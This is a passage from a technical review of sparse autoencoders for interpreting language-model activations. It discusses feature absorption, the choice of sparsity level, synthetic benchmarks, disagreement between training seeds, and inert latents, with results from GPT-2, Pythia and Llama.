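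Smaller toy networks behave differently. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained one to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The network dropped ten features and placed some of the remaining 22 in almost exactly opposite directions, with inner products of −0.9998 and −0.9999. The features in such a pair are still distinguishable to the network because their values are never negative. But the coherence is almost 1, and two opposite directions count as a single atom in the theorems.

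Activations in the smallest version of GPT-2 have 768 dimensions. Any dictionary of 16,384 atoms in that space has a coherence of at least 0.035, so the classical guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms. Arora and colleagues' theorem covers about four if the constant in its limit is one. Gerasimov and colleagues kept 64 latents active in SAEs of this size. If codes contain that many active atoms, no arrangement of the atoms would satisfy either condition.

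### Parents, children and Dorrell's condition

Independence is the least plausible assumption, because many concepts imply others. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs. If "dog" is active in 1% of samples and "labrador" in 0.1%, independence would imply that both are active in 0.001%. Both are actually active in 0.1%, a hundred times as often.

Dorrell derives what the usual objective does with such pairs, without assuming any model of the data. He minimises the average of

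‖Ax + b − y‖² + 2λ‖x‖₁,

where b is a fixed offset, the atoms have unit length and the codes are non-negative. The codes are free to take the best values for each sample, so the result does not depend on an encoder. At a local minimum, every atom i must satisfy a condition on the samples in which it is inactive. Some weighted average over those samples, with the same non-negative weights for all j, must give

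weighted average of x_j = (1 − ⟨A_i, A_j⟩) × overall average of x_j for every atom j.

Two independent sparse atoms easily meet this condition, because each takes its full range of values while the other is off. A parent and child, such as "dog" and "labrador", cannot meet it, because "labrador" is always inactive when "dog" is. This makes the left-hand side zero, while the right-hand side is zero only if the two atoms are identical.

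A small change to the dictionary shows why the objective rejects the pair. Let A_p be the parent's atom and A_c the child's. Replace A_c with A_c + tA_p and reduce the parent's coefficient by tx_c:

x_c(A_c + tA_p) + (x_p − tx_c)A_p = x_cA_c + x_pA_p.

The reconstruction stays the same. The parent is active whenever the child is, so the parent's coefficient stays positive for small t. That coefficient falls by tx_c, while rescaling the new child atom to unit length raises the child's coefficient by only about t⟨A_c, A_p⟩x_c. The penalty therefore falls unless the atoms are identical.

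Suppose the atoms are orthogonal and both coefficients are 1. At t = 1, the parent latent, "dog", still has the right atom but activates only on dogs other than labradors. For labradors, the sum of the coefficients has dropped from 2 to 1.41. The new child atom points halfway between "labrador" and "dog", 45 degrees from the true "labrador" direction. Researchers call this feature absorption.

In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a "dog" latent might be replaced by one latent for each breed, each combining "dog" with that breed. Dorrell treats absorption as a special case, in which the parent "dog" latent comes to represent only dogs of no listed breed. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, which makes his condition much easier to satisfy.

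The missing parent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a "dog" direction. We also cannot determine the number of features by adding latents. Whenever a sample uses two latents with different atoms, a single latent aligned with their sum has a lower sparsity penalty, so splitting can continue until every direction in the data has its own latent.

### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On the training distribution, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of the 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Sampled groups of up to 100 latents also met it. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and code did. Applying the SAE to other layers produced more violations the further the layer was from layer 8.

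Most violations involved a parent latent and its child. On English text, one latent responds to French loan words. On French Wikipedia, it is active so often that it is present wherever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" is active. In code, a latent for stray spaces responds to indentation, and it is active wherever the latent that represents islands and beaches on web pages is active.

The pairwise test is easy to pass, because one sample in which "labrador" is active without "dog" can be enough. For orthogonal atoms, the coefficient in that sample only has to reach its average over all samples, including those where it is zero. If the latent is active in 0.1% of samples, that average is about a thousandth of its usual strength when active. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to an idealised SAE. The clean result on web text is therefore weak evidence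 that the SAE is optimal and no evidence that its atoms are true.

The failures on distant data matter more. GPT-2 is the same network on English and French text, but the dictionary that this objective favours depends on which features are always active when others are in the data. Even an SAE that fits its training data perfectly may therefore describe the same model poorly on other text.

### The wrong number of active latents

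Practitioners choose the average number of active latents (L0) and usually treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value. If it is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features, which improves reconstruction, and if it is too high, the SAE finds degenerate solutions that also mix features.

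Suppose the data contain two orthonormal atoms, a and b, with coefficients of 1, and an SAE is limited to one latent per sample. If the latent for a stays aligned with a, and a fifth of the samples containing b also contain a, the reconstruction error is lowest when the latent for b tilts 13 degrees towards a. If half of them contain a, the best tilt is 32 degrees. With two latents per sample, the true atoms would reconstruct every sample, so neither latent would need to tilt. If a and b occurred independently, a would accompany b so rarely that the tilt would be negligible.

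Bal's toy network shows the opposite error. On average only about one of its 22 represented features is active. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Latents kept per sample | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
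| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The reconstruction loss falls by a factor of 34, while recovery drops sharply to 11%. That is about how often 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match a given feature closely enough to count as recovery. With more active latents than dimensions, the SAE can reconstruct the data from almost any atoms, as it can in the plane.

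Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. They propose a measure that finds the correct L0 in toy models. In language models, the value it gives agrees with the L0 at which a few latents best predict known properties of the text. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't independently confirm the value, because the true number of active features is unknown.

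### Benchmarks with known atoms

Artificial data can show whether an SAE finds the right atoms when its settings are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the true number of latents and the true L0 of 20. It reports that BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting, which the paper calls "constant".

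This is a very hard problem. Wainwright's formula for the lasso with a known random dictionary puts the transition at about 340 dimensions for 20 active atoms out of 3,200. The formula is asymptotic, but it suggests that even a decoder given the true atoms could struggle in 100 dimensions. The *Sanity Checks* result shows that an SAE can have high explained variance with almost no recovery. It does not show that SAEs would fail on easier data, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did well in Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

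Neither data set has the hierarchies that language seems to have, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations with correlated and hierarchical features in *SynthSAEBench*. The standard version has 16,384 random directions, some of them arranged in a four-level hierarchy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for it. The first pairs each learned atom with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosines. The second uses the F1 score to compare when a latent is active with when its best-matching feature is active. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent finds.

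Absorption causes two errors, and each of these scores shows only one of them. If labradors make up 10% of dog samples in the orthogonal example, the absorbed "dog" latent has a cosine of 1 but an F1 of 0.95, while the "labrador" latent has a perfect F1 but a cosine of 0.71.

On *SynthSAEBench*, as in language-model SAEs, better reconstruction does not always mean better latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents greedily much as orthogonal matching pursuit does, used cross-talk between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true directions. Closing the amortisation gap can therefore make a wrong dictionary fit the data better.

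### SAEs trained from different seeds

If the true atoms are identifiable and training finds all of them, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder's atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each, and found that only 42% of latents were shared.

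For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Agreement on Pythia fell with more latents or a higher K and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the latents agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. The penalty may help because its value can differ between dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well with K latents.

Two results count against the charitable explanation that the model has far more features than the SAE has latents and each run finds a different selection. First, larger SAEs should then overlap more, but they overlap less. Second, across nine seeds, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. The chance must therefore vary widely, with some latents reappearing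 almost every time and others almost never.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was 75%, but the model, SAE size and matching rule differ from those of Paulo and Belrose, so the higher figure doesn't mean training has improved.

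The unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or next-word prediction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations more often described fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones' lower activity. Reconstruction and prediction still worsened much less than when they removed stable latents.

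As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and roughly the same subspace in every run. In a synthetic model with true atoms confined to such a subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual atoms. The atoms behind the unstable latents may therefore not be identifiable from the data, as with two-atom codes in the plane. If so, more training would not help.

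Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence of correct recovery than it seems. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, while convergence theorems with a constant of one would require a start within about nine degrees of the true atom in 768 dimensions. The absorbed "labrador" atom is 45 degrees from the true one, so it would count as a match. Because absorption lowers the objective, training may also produce the same wrong atom from every seed.

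### Atoms that match but never respond

Even a nearly perfect atom can belong to a latent that does nothing when its feature is present. Bal tested this in the toy network with 22 represented features. After scoring recovery by absolute cosine, he presented each feature alone, set its matched latent to zero and measured the change in the network's output. In a separate test, he forced the latent on when the feature was absent.

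In the SAE with K = 4, all 22 features passed the cosine threshold of 0.90. But two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were each matched to a latent that never became active, so removing that latent had no effect.

Both cases occur because features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE learned one atom for that line. The score ignored the sign, so it matched both features to that atom. But the latent responds only to positive inputs along its direction, so it was active on every sample with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Although the latent could not be used to detect feature 8, forcing it to a negative value did produce that feature, with 310 times as much effect on feature 8 as on the others.

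The problem is partly due to Bal's scoring rule, which ignored signs and let two features match the same learned atom. The theorems can ignore signs because their coefficients can be positive or negative, but SAE latents are nonnegative. The theorems also match each true atom to a different learned one. With a signed cosine, feature 8 would have counted as missing.

A latent can also have the right atom but fail to be among the K latents that activate. Bal found this mainly in the SAE with K = 13. The abstract says that up to 77% of features passing the threshold in a degraded SAE were inert, but that figure is 17 of all 22 best matches, whether or not they passed, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing. In a rerun, 18 of the 22 features (82%) passed, and three of those were inert. This SAE had recovered only about 11% of features in earlier runs, and Bal gives no specific reason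 for the increase, so the exact rates for this SAE deserve little weight.

Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a published SAE for GPT-2 small. He estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts that expressed it and eight that didn't, and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts matched a latent at that threshold, and one of the matched latents was inert. With so few matches, the underlying rate of inert latents among them could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%.

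### Success outside the theorems

The strongest defense of SAEs is that the theorems give sufficient conditions, so violating them does not imply failure. Algorithms often succeed far outside the proven range, as NOODL and TopK SAEs did on synthetic data. This answers the objection that GPT-2's activations have too much overlap between atoms, or too many active atoms, for the guarantees to apply. It also partly answers the objection about non-negative coefficients, which do little harm if the overlaps between atoms have mixed signs.

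Seed dependence needs a different remedy, and Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial one. They pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained new SAEs from them. After brief training, these SAEs contained more reproducible latents than ordinary ones and explained nearly as much variance. A user can therefore avoid many seed-dependent atoms, although reproducible atoms may still be wrong.

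The reply fails for absorption because the true dictionary is not a minimum of the objective, so a better optimiser would move further away from it. Setting L0 too low causes the same problem, but choosing a better value may fix it.

Partly recovered features can still be useful. Shi and colleagues describe successful uses in detecting concepts and editing models, and they say these uses require different evidence from explaining a network's computation. Someone who wants to detect dogs can combine an absorbed "dog" latent with the latents for individual breeds and check the result on labelled text. Bal's intervention tests can show whether a latent works for detection, steering or both.

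Some purposes require an SAE to be complete as well as useful. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features, so that one could verify a property such as "the model will never lie". This verification fails if the list lacks the relevant feature, and in their experiment some readable latents appeared in only one of nine runs.
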